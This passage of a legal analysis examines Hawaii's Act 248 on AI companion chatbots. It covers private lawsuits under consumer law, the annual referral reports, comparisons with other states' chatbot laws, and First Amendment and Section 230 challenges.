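HD3's stronger bar applied "notwithstanding any other law to the contrary". William Caron, the resident who quoted the Hawaii girl's conversations, feared that this would block claims even where a company had also broken existing consumer law. He said so in comments for the same April hearing as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's testimony. The wording did not clearly go that far, because it covered only actions that enforced or relied on the bill, but it would have given operators a strong argument that such claims were barred. The Act's version only tells courts how to interpret the Act, so it is much harder to read as removing claims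 that exist under other law.

If a persona falsely claims to be a licensed counselor, a woman who pays $15 a month to talk to it could sue for deception under section 480-2 itself, without mentioning the Act. Subsection (h) would help her because it adds the Act's duties and remedies to those under other laws and does not relieve operators of any other obligation.

She might not recover much, though. Hawaii's intermediate appeals court has held that section 480-13 does not cover personal injury or damages for mental distress. She could receive $1,000 or three times her subscription fees, whichever is greater, but no compensation for the effect of bad advice on her health.

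A family whose child had died would therefore need to bring another claim, such as negligence, product liability or wrongful death. Subsection (h) does not limit those claims, and Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI shows that such a case can survive an early challenge.

The family would probably want to tell the jury that the operator lacked the suicide protocol the Act required. Courts often let plaintiffs use a company's breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The operator would object that this uses the Act to "support" a private action. The family has the better argument, because a negligence claim exists without the Act, and the Act's requirement would only help show what a careful company would have done. But the Act's wording is vague enough that a court could rule the other way.

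Section 480-2 allows anyone to sue over unfair methods of competition. Hawaii hotel workers successfully used it in a dispute over tips to enforce another section of chapter 481B, which contains the Act. A company that followed the Act and lost users to a rival that ignored it might try a similar claim, but subsection (f) would probably defeat that claim too, unless the company could show that the rival's conduct was unfair competition for some other reason.

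### The case for and against private enforcement

Caron argued that families needed a way to act when an overburdened agency could not, and that companies might treat occasional state enforcement as a cost of doing business. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance added that private lawsuits would reduce the burden on the two state offices. OCP's request for staff supports both Caron and Tobin.

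Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, drawing on his experience developing products at Amazon and Microsoft, told lawmakers that potential legal liability was "a major consideration" when companies decided whether to pay for safety changes. An operator's risk of being sued by a parent does not depend on the state's enforcement priorities.

Opponents said less about this in the hearings on SB3001. Aidgentic was concerned about liability for other companies' models, and that concern would be greater if every user could sue.

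A stronger argument against private lawsuits is that the Act doesn't define key terms, including "evidence-based methods" and "clear and conspicuous". A state office can choose serious cases and apply one interpretation to all of them, while private lawyers who can recover their fees have more reason to sue over every ambiguous phrase. Operators might respond to that risk defensively, for example by ending any conversation that mentions suicide.

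Existing law would limit that problem. The $1,000 minimum does not apply in class actions, and consumers must show an actual injury. A federal court once refused to rule for a plaintiff who had shown no harm from a debt collector's failure to register with the state. A user who merely missed a disclaimer would probably have the same difficulty.

The exclusion of personal injury also means ordinary consumer lawsuits would have offered families less than either side suggested. The legislature would have had to write a broader right to sue into the Act to compensate them for a death or psychological injury. For a parent, the most useful part of section 480-13 may be the power to seek a court order. Legislators could have let parents sue for these orders and left fines to the state, which would have reduced the incentive to sue over trivial violations.

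### The annual report

From 1 January 2028, operators must submit an annual report to the Behavioral Health Administration, part of the state health department. It must contain three items:

- the number of times the operator referred someone to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm
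- its protocols for prohibiting replies that promote suicidal ideation, suicidal actions or self-harm

The first report will therefore cover referrals made in 2027. The Act sets no filing deadline within the year. It does not limit the count to users in Hawaii, so one operator might report local referrals and another its worldwide total. The department can compare operators' figures only if it obtains them on the same basis.

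Operators may not include identifiers or personal information about users in their annual reports. The conferees deleted the bill's definition of "personal information", but this should rarely matter, because an operator can give a total or describe a protocol without naming anyone.

The Act does not require the health department to publish the reports, check them or send them to the offices that enforce the law. The Legislature's conference report does not explain why operators report to the health department instead of the commerce department. The health department is better qualified to judge a suicide protocol, but OCP, part of the commerce department, will have to ask the health department for information that might reveal a violation. A journalist or parent could request a report under Hawaii's public records law, though an operator might argue that parts of it are confidential business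 information.

The protocols are potentially the most useful part. An investigator could read that an operator refers every user who mentions self-harm, then test the companion to see whether it does. The referral count is much less informative. Consider three hypothetical companions, each of which reports 1,000 referrals:

| Companion | Messages from users in crisis | Correct referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Reported total | Share of crisis messages that got a referral |
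|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| B | 10,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The reported number is the same for all three companions, even though companion A works fairly well, B misses most people in crisis, and C mostly refers people who don't need help.

The count also depends on the size of the service. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a service of ChatGPT's size gave each of those users one referral, it would report about 1.2 million referrals. A startup with 10,000 users and the same rate would report 15. Neither number would show whether the companion had encouraged someone to self-harm before giving the referral.

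A low referral count could be especially misleading because it might look like evidence that few users were in crisis. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested rarely offered referrals, so their operators might report low counts even if many users were in crisis.

To interpret the count, the department would need at least the number of active users and the results of tests showing how often the system misses a crisis. But under the Act, the report "shall include only the information listed". Operators therefore cannot volunteer their test results in the report, and the department would have to ask for them separately.

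## How the Act compares with other states' laws

Hawaii was one of twelve states with a companion chatbot law when Tobey and colleagues counted them on 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

Two of the twelve states have since passed second laws to protect minors. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September, according to CalMatters (2026). New York's governor signed a law in October that is almost certainly the bill lawmakers approved on 5 June, described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The twelve states now have at least fourteen laws between them.

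Other counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave a total of twelve states in June, before Hawaii's governor signed the Act, but named only eleven. These totals exclude laws that cover only mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues found at least eight such laws.

### Was Hawaii among the first?

The dates don't support the Hawaii House Democrats' claim, in their May announcement, that the bill would set "some of the nation's first" protections of this kind. New York included its rules for companion chatbots in its 2025–26 budget, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, and they took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on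 1 January 2026.

Several more states passed laws in spring 2026. Oregon's legislature passed *Senate Bill 1546* on 5 March, and Washington's passed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* on 11 March. Idaho followed in early April, and Nebraska's governor signed *Legislative Bill 525* on 14 April. At least six states had therefore passed laws before Hawaii's final vote on 6 May. In the same announcement, quoted by Maui Now, Representative Trish La Chica more accurately said Hawaii was "joining a growing national movement".

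Hawaii's Act took effect on signing, making it the third AI companion law in force. It was the first in force with an hourly reminder for minors, a ban on unpredictable rewards and a rule against discouraging minors from leaving. New York's 2025 law has no special duties toward minors, and California's SB 243 has no rules on rewards or leaving.

### Seven laws compared

The entries below are based on the text of each law, with two exceptions. The description of New York's duties is based on Tobey and colleagues and the public radio station WSHU (2025), and the start dates for New York, Oregon and SB 243 are from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The text of SB 1119 is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

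| Law | Products covered | Reminder interval | Crisis duties | Limits on emotional manipulation of minors | Private right of action | Reporting | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 248 | Companions with three listed features; no exemptions | Minors: permanent disclaimer, or start of session and hourly | Referral; evidence-based measurement; no passing as human in a crisis | Unpredictable rewards; discouraging users from leaving | No | To health department, from 2028 | 14 July 2026 |
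| New York, 2025 law | Nearly the same definition, with business and productivity exemptions | Everyone: three hours | Detection and referral | None | No | None | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship; three exemptions | Minors: three hours | Preventing self-harm content; referral; evidence-based measurement | None | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation | To state suicide prevention office, from July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
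| California, SB 1119 | Same definition; campus and workplace exemptions | Minors: periodic, no set interval | Minors: referral, plus parental notice or a direct crisis line connection if danger is imminent | Romance, claims of emotion, flattery, encouraging reliance and others | Yes, for actual harm to a child | Published safety policy; audits by 2029 | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship; four exemptions | Everyone: start and three hours. Minors: start and hourly | Detection, including eating disorders; referral; preventing self-harm content | Eight techniques, including romance and guilt over leaving | Yes, through consumer protection act | Protocol and referral count online and in the app | 1 January 2027 |
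| Oregon, SB 1546 | Nearly the same definition as Hawaii's; three exemptions | Minors: three hours | Evidence-based detection; referral; follow-up based on clinical practice | Dependence, romance, rewards, guilt over leaving | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation | Published annually | 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Public software that primarily simulates conversation; seven exemptions | Minors: permanent disclaimer, or start of session and three hours | Referral | Dependence, romance, unpredictable rewards | No | None | 1 July 2027 |

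Oregon and Nebraska limit statements of romance or dependence only as examples of output that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. An operator could argue that "I love you" from a chatbot clearly labeled as a machine wouldn't mislead anyone in that way. Washington and SB 1119 restrict simulated romance directly.

California may also have left a six-month gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the limits on sexual content. The deletion has no effective date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. Unless lawmakers fix this, Hawaii will have stricter rules for minors than California during those six months.

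### General assistants

The Act covers fewer products than most of the laws in the table because a system must have all three listed features, including asking unprompted questions about feelings. New York's and Oregon's laws are slightly narrower because they use almost the same list and add exemptions.

California and Washington define the chatbots their laws cover by what the chatbots can do, whereas Hawaii's definition depends on what the maker designed the chatbot to do. ChatGPT can remember a user and sustain a friendship over many conversations, so it probably meets California's and Washington's definitions even if OpenAI never intended it as a friend. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service and productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that.

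Nebraska's definition doesn't require any relationship. It is essentially the one in HD1, the Hawaii House's first draft, with the same seven exemptions, and it covers standalone general assistants such as the Gemini app. Eichen and Leong put Colorado, Idaho and Iowa in the same group, and Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The law would probably apply to a similar case that arose in California after July 2027. In Hawaii, the state would first have to prove that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship and to ask unprompted emotional questions.

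California, Washington, Oregon and Nebraska also define operators more broadly than Hawaii does. In those states, a company that makes a chatbot available is an operator even if another company developed it.

### Hourly and three-hour reminders

According to MultiState, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them at that interval only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Hawaii's one-hour interval is among the shortest in the country, but it applies only if the operator chooses timed notices over a permanent disclaimer.

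The permanent disclaimer makes a large difference. For the 15-year-old who gave her real age and chats from 7:00 to 10:30 p.m. without a pause, these are the minimum requirements:

- In Washington, she sees four notices that the companion is a machine, but none has to suggest a break.
- Under Oregon's law and SB 243, she gets a reminder to take a break at 10:00.
- In Hawaii and Nebraska, she may see only a disclaimer and no break reminder.
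- Under SB 1119, her session ends at 8:00 unless a parent has changed the default limit.

The hourly rules in Hawaii and Washington can leave a user without a break reminder in cases where the three-hour rules in Oregon's law and California's SB 243 guarantee one. The evidence that reminders change behavior is weak, so California's time limit may matter more than how often reminders appear.

### Lawsuits by users

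Oregon's law and California's SB 243 let an injured user recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while Hawaii's Act gives users no claim for damages. For example, if a chatbot failed to give an Oregon teenager a required break reminder on each of twenty evenings, she could claim $20,000, provided she could show an injury and the court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation.

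California chose a different remedy in SB 1119. A child can recover only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. This discourages lawsuits over trivial violations but gives families a direct claim for the kind of injury that prompted the law. SB 243's $1,000 minimum still applies to its surviving duties, such as the crisis protocol.

Orrick lists Washington and Oregon as states that allow suits for statutory damages, but Washington's HB 2225 sets no fixed sum. It relies on the state's consumer protection act, under which a court can triple actual damages up to $25,000, as Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains. That act covers only injury to business or property, which excludes most of the harm a companion chatbot could do to a child. Washington families therefore have less of an advantage over Hawaii families than the table suggests.

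Hawaii's public penalties are comparatively strong. For 5,000 violations, Nebraska's cap would limit an operator's penalties to $500,000, while Hawaii's minimum would be $2.5 million. But Nebraska's attorney general can also recover actual damages for people harmed. SB 1119 allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

Hawaii also gives families less information. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish their crisis protocols and referral counts. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts this with California, where operators report to a state office. But California's SB 243 also requires operators to publish their protocols and requires the office to post data from the reports. Hawaii's Act does not require anyone to publish anything, so a parent in Honolulu might learn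 more about a companion from its Washington disclosures than from Hawaii's health department.

### One app in three states

Imagine a companion app that teenagers use in Hawaii, California and Washington, and whose operator wants a single teenage version that is lawful in all three. From July 2027, it would need at least these features:

| Feature | Strictest rule | State that sets it |
|---|---|---|
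| Age | Use age information from the device or app store, or give all users the child protections | California |
| Notices | At the start and every hour, say that the companion is not human and suggest a break | Washington for the timing, Hawaii for the break |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes this | California |
| Memory and push notifications | Off unless a parent turns them on | California |
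| Persona | No simulated romance or claims to be human, sentient or capable of emotion | California |
| Leaving | No outputs that discourage the user from leaving | Hawaii |
| Rewards | No points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | Hawaii |
| Praise and spending | No excessive praise, and no requests for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship | California and Washington |
| Sexual content | No explicit or suggestive dialogue, and no sexual comments on the user's body | Washington and Hawaii |
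| Crisis detection | Evidence-based detection of suicidal ideation and self-harm, including eating disorders | All three in combination |
| Imminent danger | Notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | California |

California would also require the operator to test its product before release and publish a child safety policy. Washington would require it to post its crisis protocol and referral count. The operator would have to file separate reports in California and Hawaii. California's audit rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

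The rules in the table do not conflict with one another. An operator that already met California's and Washington's requirements would need few changes to comply with Hawaii's. It would have to stop giving random rewards, mention taking a break in its hourly notice, and tighten its controls on replies that discourage users from leaving. Hawaii bans such replies outright, while California and Washington require only reasonable measures against them. The operator would also have to extend to adults the measures against encouraging serious violence that SB 1119 requires only for children.

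Some of the rules make others redundant. Under California's one-hour limit, Washington's hourly notice would appear just as the session ended, so it would matter only if a parent had extended the limit.

California's memory rule could also affect whether Hawaii's Act applies. Hawaii's definition of an AI companion requires memory, so an operator that switches memory off for teenagers could argue that the teenage version is not an AI companion in Hawaii. The state could reply that the operator designed the system with memory and only let parents control whether it is on. That reply seems stronger if many parents turn memory on.

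### Is this a patchwork?

Eichen and Leong conclude that the twelve states' laws are "more alike than they are different", and MultiState sees states moving toward a consensus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) instead describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", and companies that share this view often want one national standard. The tracker counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, but most bills never become law, so the count is a poor measure of what operators must do.

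The texts mostly support Eichen and Leong. Hawaii's definition of an AI companion closely matches New York's, while its disclaimer option, rewards rule and limits on sexual content closely match Nebraska's. Its definition of artificial intelligence matches California's word for word, and its annual report has almost the same contents as California's. Tobey and colleagues say only Hawaii's phrase "evidence-based methods" resembles Oregon's reference to clinical practice, but California's SB 243 had already used that phrase.

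A company that complies with one state's law may still violate another's, even when the wording is similar. Morgan Lewis correctly warned in April that following California's SB 243 would not ensure compliance in Washington or Oregon, because SB 243 lacked those states' limits on manipulation. Connecticut's law differs even more because it prohibits offering an AI companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions. Taking reasonable measures to prevent those interactions may therefore not be enough.

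For a dedicated companion app, the objection to a patchwork of state laws is mainly about cost. One strict version of the app can satisfy Hawaii, California and Washington, but the operator must still pay for legal advice, testing and several sets of reports. Those costs are hardest on small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) recorded objections that the bill was burdensome, expensive for startups and overlapped with SB 243. The final law addresses some of these objections by delaying audits for smaller companies and removing the overlapping duties. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter from April, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it but called it "an important step in the right direction".

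The complaint is stronger for general assistants and products such as tutoring bots, because the laws' definitions differ more than their duties do. A tutoring bot that remembers its students could fall under Nebraska's exemption for narrow topics and Washington's for curriculum tools, but its maker would still need to analyze Hawaii's law separately, because it has no exemptions. The maker may have to check twelve times whether the bot meets a definition before it knows whether any of the duties apply.

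Regulators could reduce some of this uncertainty without new legislation. In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for judging "reasonable measures", a phrase that Hawaii's Act also uses but does not define. Tobey and colleagues report that the factors include how effective the available safeguards are and whether the operator tested, monitored and fixed its product. Hawaii's courts would not have to follow Colorado's rules, but an operator could use them as a checklist in both states.

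Operators can also build separate versions for different states. Many already need a user's rough location to show local crisis services, and could use it to turn on the strictest features only where the law requires them. For example, a company could stop its companion from declaring romantic love to a thirteen-year-old in Washington but still allow it in Hawaii.

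## Free speech and federal law

An operator could ask a federal court to block the Act. Its main argument would be that the Act violates the First Amendment, which applies to state laws as well as federal ones. Nobody appears to have sued over the Act by early December 2026, but the trade association NetChoice is challenging several states' social media laws.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The best-known ruling on this question came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, first held that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men barred from buying beer.

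Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made any expressive choice if a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

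*The Listener’s First Amendment* points out that Conway's refusal depended on how early the case was. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, and it would not bind a court in Hawaii.

The ruling drew heavy criticism. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that strings of words are speech by definition and that the only open question was who was speaking. The digital rights group EFF warned that without First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticized it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argued that AI output is speech, not conduct. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested AI output could be expressive.

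The critics are probably right about the systems the Act covers. Barrett's doubt was about software that makes choices no person has made. But a system is an AI companion under the Act only if someone designed it to simulate a relationship, and choosing a character's temperament and way of speaking is much like what a novelist does. A court will therefore probably treat a companion's replies as speech.

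### Content, conduct and scrutiny

Some of the Act's rules do not restrict speech. A ban on random bonus points, for example, limits what an app can give users, regardless of what its characters say. Courts are most suspicious of content-based rules, which apply because of the subject or message of speech.

| Type of rule | What the state must usually show |
|---|---|
| Regulates conduct or a product feature | A rational basis |
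| Requires a factual commercial notice | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |
| Burdens speech only incidentally | An important interest, without burdening much more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it (strict scrutiny) |

Protecting children does not exempt a law from strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

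*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gave states more room to regulate sexual material. Texas required a website to verify users' ages if more than a third of the site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the law burdened adults' rights only incidentally. That reasoning does not extend to a companion chatbot's flattery or messages urging a teenager to stay, because such speech is not obscene for minors.

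Lower courts have been less consistent about design features. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Hawaii, mostly refused to block a California law on personalized feeds for minors. It thought some algorithms that merely respond to users' behavior might not be expressive. But it blocked a rule about showing minors a post's "like" count because that rule was content-based. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce limits on teenagers' use of social media before courts had fully considered the First Amendment issues, according to the trade association CCIA.

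In *Garcia*, Conway distinguished defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, from ideas expressed within it. In a post, Goldman called this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument is too sweeping, since a court can judge a missing screen-time tool without reading any conversations. But it is a strong objection to treating a character's emotional pleas as merely a design feature.

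### Required notices

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows states to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit applied this exception to a Berkeley rule that required shops to tell phone buyers about federal radiation guidelines. It held that governments may require such a notice even if it doesn't correct a deception. CTIA, the wireless association that lost the case, later asked Hawaii to narrow SB3001.

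In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to a California law that required pregnancy centers to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notices were not about the centers' own services and that their subject was controversial.

Current lawsuits over social media warning labels test the same limits. NetChoice is challenging mental health warnings in New York, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. NetChoice is also challenging such labels in Minnesota, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*, and in California, according to *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026), which reported on the suit in October.

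Companies dispute those labels' warning that a product may harm users' mental health. Hawaii's notice discloses only that a companion is artificial intelligence, which no operator can seriously deny. The January bill's warning about unsuitability for minors most resembled the labels now in court, but the Senate dropped it.

### Hawaii's deepfake law

Hawaii had recently lost a free speech case over another AI law. On 30 January 2026, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Act 191 of 2024, which restricted deceptive deepfakes in election advertising. The act banned distributing them with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. The plaintiffs were a satirical website and a Honolulu resident who posts political satire.

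The law exempted deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). But she found that the state had less restrictive options, such as fact-checking and teaching voters to spot deepfakes. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy would help and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The state also gave no evidence that its existing laws, such as those on defamation and election fraud, were inadequate.

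Park also found the law unconstitutionally vague because it punished people for creating a risk rather than causing actual harm. That left speakers to guess what might influence an election and let officials enforce the law according to their own political views. In May, Hawaii settled and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case page from ADF, which represented the plaintiffs.

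The decision applies only partly to the Act. Political satire has the strongest First Amendment protection, and a companion's private conversation is usually not political. Answering false speech with more speech also works less well in private. Other people can reply to a fake campaign video, but not to a companion that tells a 13-year-old in a private chat that it needs her. The Act's AI notice also doesn't spoil a joke, as a large disclaimer across a parody would.

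Park's demand for evidence is a bigger problem for Hawaii. She noted that nothing in Act 191's legislative history indicated whether lawmakers had considered less restrictive options. Act 248's findings describe harms to minors at length but do not explain why parental tools, education or existing consumer law would be inadequate. In a challenge to one of the content-based duties, the state would have to present evidence in court that these alternatives are inadequate.

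### The Attorney General's advice

Eleven days after losing the deepfake case, the Attorney General's office warned senators in testimony that SB3001's limits on human-like statements to minors could be content-based. The office also considered two phrases potentially vague, "statements that simulate emotional dependence" and "romantic or sexual innuendos". It said officials might enforce them arbitrarily because the bill defined neither. The office recommended deleting the limits.

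The office was less worried about the limits on sexually explicit content. The bill defined that term, and *Paxton* confirmed that states have more power over such material. But the office wanted a definition of "sexually objectify", and the Act uses the one it suggested almost word for word.

By April, the House had restored and expanded the limits on manipulation. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General told the House judiciary committee that it supported the bill's purpose and saw a strong government interest in protecting minors from manipulative design. It proposed definitions rather than asking the committee to remove the limits. A "romantic relationship", for example, would have meant interactions simulating a relationship "based on emotional and physical attraction" that could lead to long-term intimacy.

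The office did not withdraw its February warning. The new definitions addressed its concern about vagueness but not its concern about content, because a ban on simulated romance restricts a type of content however clearly it is worded. The conferees then deleted the limits and their definitions. That was legally safer, although a court might have upheld a narrow rule against an operator simulating romance with users it knew were children.

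### The industry's objections

NetChoice and CCIA opposed SB3001, but neither made a detailed First Amendment case against it. NetChoice's *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026) described disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors around sexual content as "thoughtful policy concepts". NetChoice objected mainly to the bill's data and advertising rules, broad definition, annual reports and penalties.

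Lawmakers later removed the data rules, the broad definition and the penalty clause, though chapter 480's uncapped penalties still apply. Her objections to the reports and to the limits on behavioral design remain relevant. She argued that publishing details of safety systems would give bad actors a roadmap for evading them, but the Act doesn't require the health department to publish the reports.

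On 1 April, CCIA said that SB3001 and a social media bill, SB2761, together raised "serious constitutional concerns", but its specific First Amendment arguments were about SB2761. On SB3001, it mostly repeated its complaint that the bill was too broad, which the switch to AI companions largely addressed.

CCIA's request to end the protections for minors at age thirteen could still matter in court, because a rule that seems reasonable for a nine-year-old may restrict too much speech for a seventeen-year-old.

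### Which duties are most exposed?

The table ranks the main duties from least to most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The ratings are predictions, since courts have little experience with laws like this one.

| Duty | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-time tools and the ban on unpredictable rewards | Rational basis | Very low |
| Notice that a companion is AI | Test for factual notices | Low |
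| Suicide protocol and crisis referral | Test for factual notices, or strict scrutiny | Low to moderate |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Moderate |
| Measures against encouraging serious violence | Strict scrutiny, unless courts interpret the duty narrowly | Moderate to high |
| Ban on discouraging minors from leaving | Strict scrutiny | High |

**AI notices.** The state's best argument is that the notice is short, true and about the operator's own product. An operator could reply that a permanent label spoils a fictional role-play, particularly for a teenager who already knows the character isn't real. This argument would probably fail, because a small label leaves the story unchanged.

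The hourly reminder to take a break is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it gives advice rather than stating a fact. But operators can satisfy the Act with a permanent disclaimer instead. This option makes the rule easier to defend, though it weakens the rule as a safety measure.

**Crisis protocols.** Like the notice in *NIFLA*, a crisis referral directs people to someone else's services. An operator could also argue that the duty depends on content, because it applies only to conversations about suicide or self-harm. But few people object to giving a suicidal person a hotline number, and operators can choose their own wording. The state also has an obvious interest in preventing deaths, and a much less restrictive way to serve it would be hard to find. The requirement to use "evidence-based methods" is more open to a vagueness challenge than to a free speech one.

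The related annual reports also carry some First Amendment risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. Hawaii requires a count of referrals and a description of safety protocols, which are more factual and much less political, but an operator challenging the requirement would still cite the case.

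**Sexual content.** *Paxton* helps the state most with explicit images. But material is obscene for minors only if it lacks serious value for them, and the Act has no exception for images with such value. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to some explicit images.

The ban on sexual comments about a minor's appearance goes beyond what *Paxton* covered, since "you look sexy" is not obscene. The state would have to argue that protecting a known child from sexual attention is a compelling interest and that the rule is narrow. That argument is fairly strong because the duty requires only reasonable measures and does not restrict what adults can read. It is also stronger because operators don't have to check anyone's age, so adults can use a companion without identifying themselves.

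**Violence.** Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state generally cannot punish someone for advocating violence unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Act does not require imminence, and this duty protects adults as well as minors. Read literally, it could cover a companion that tells a woman to fight back against an attacker, if doing so would seriously injure him.

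The state could ask the court to interpret "encourage" narrowly. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court read a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration as covering only the deliberate solicitation or facilitation of unlawful acts. If a Hawaii court read "encourage" the same way, the duty would still apply to a companion that urges a man to attack his former girlfriend, but not to one that gives advice about self-defense. The state could add that it is regulating an operator's precautions, not punishing a person's opinions.

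**Discouraging minors from leaving.** The state would argue that this rule targets a manipulative way of holding customers' attention, not an idea. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support that argument by showing that a companion can keep people chatting without making the conversation more enjoyable. The rule is also limited to known minors.

The challenger has the stronger case. To apply the rule, an official has to read the companion's words and decide whether they discourage someone from leaving. It is unclear whether "one more thing" or a tutor persona's suggestion to finish the last problem counts. The rule also has no reasonableness qualifier and no exception for emergencies.

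A challenger could also argue that the narrower rule on leaving in HB1782's second Senate draft was a less restrictive alternative, written by the legislature itself. Adding "reasonable measures" and a safety exception to the Act's rule would make it much easier to defend.

If a court invalidated one of the Act's duties, the rest of the Act could still stand, because its severability clause provides for keeping the other provisions in force. A successful challenge to the definition of an AI companion would be more serious, because every duty depends on that definition.

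### Does Section 230 protect operators?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The section also overrides inconsistent state laws.

Section 230's protection does not cover information that a company helped to create, "in whole or in part". An AI companion's model writes its replies, so the operator appears to be at least partly responsible for them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230 for this reason, though his remark was not a ruling.

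An operator's best response is that the model learned from other people's text and is answering the user's prompt. That argument would be more persuasive for a search tool that quotes a web page than for a character that composes a new declaration of love. User-written personas fall in between. If a user writes a character's opening line and the service displays it unchanged, the operator has a good argument that the line is the user's, but that argument is weaker for the replies the model then generates.

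Several duties would still apply even if Section 230 covered the AI's replies. A court could enforce the requirements to display a notice, adopt a suicide protocol and provide screen-time tools without treating the operator as the publisher of anyone's words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to let a suit over the design of a Snapchat speed filter proceed.

The two defenses are also hard to combine, because an operator that calls its companion's replies its own protected expression will struggle to argue that somebody else provided them. Goldman noted in the post that Character.AI avoided a similar problem in *Garcia* by relying on listeners' rights, so it did not have to say who the speaker was.

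### The executive order on state AI laws

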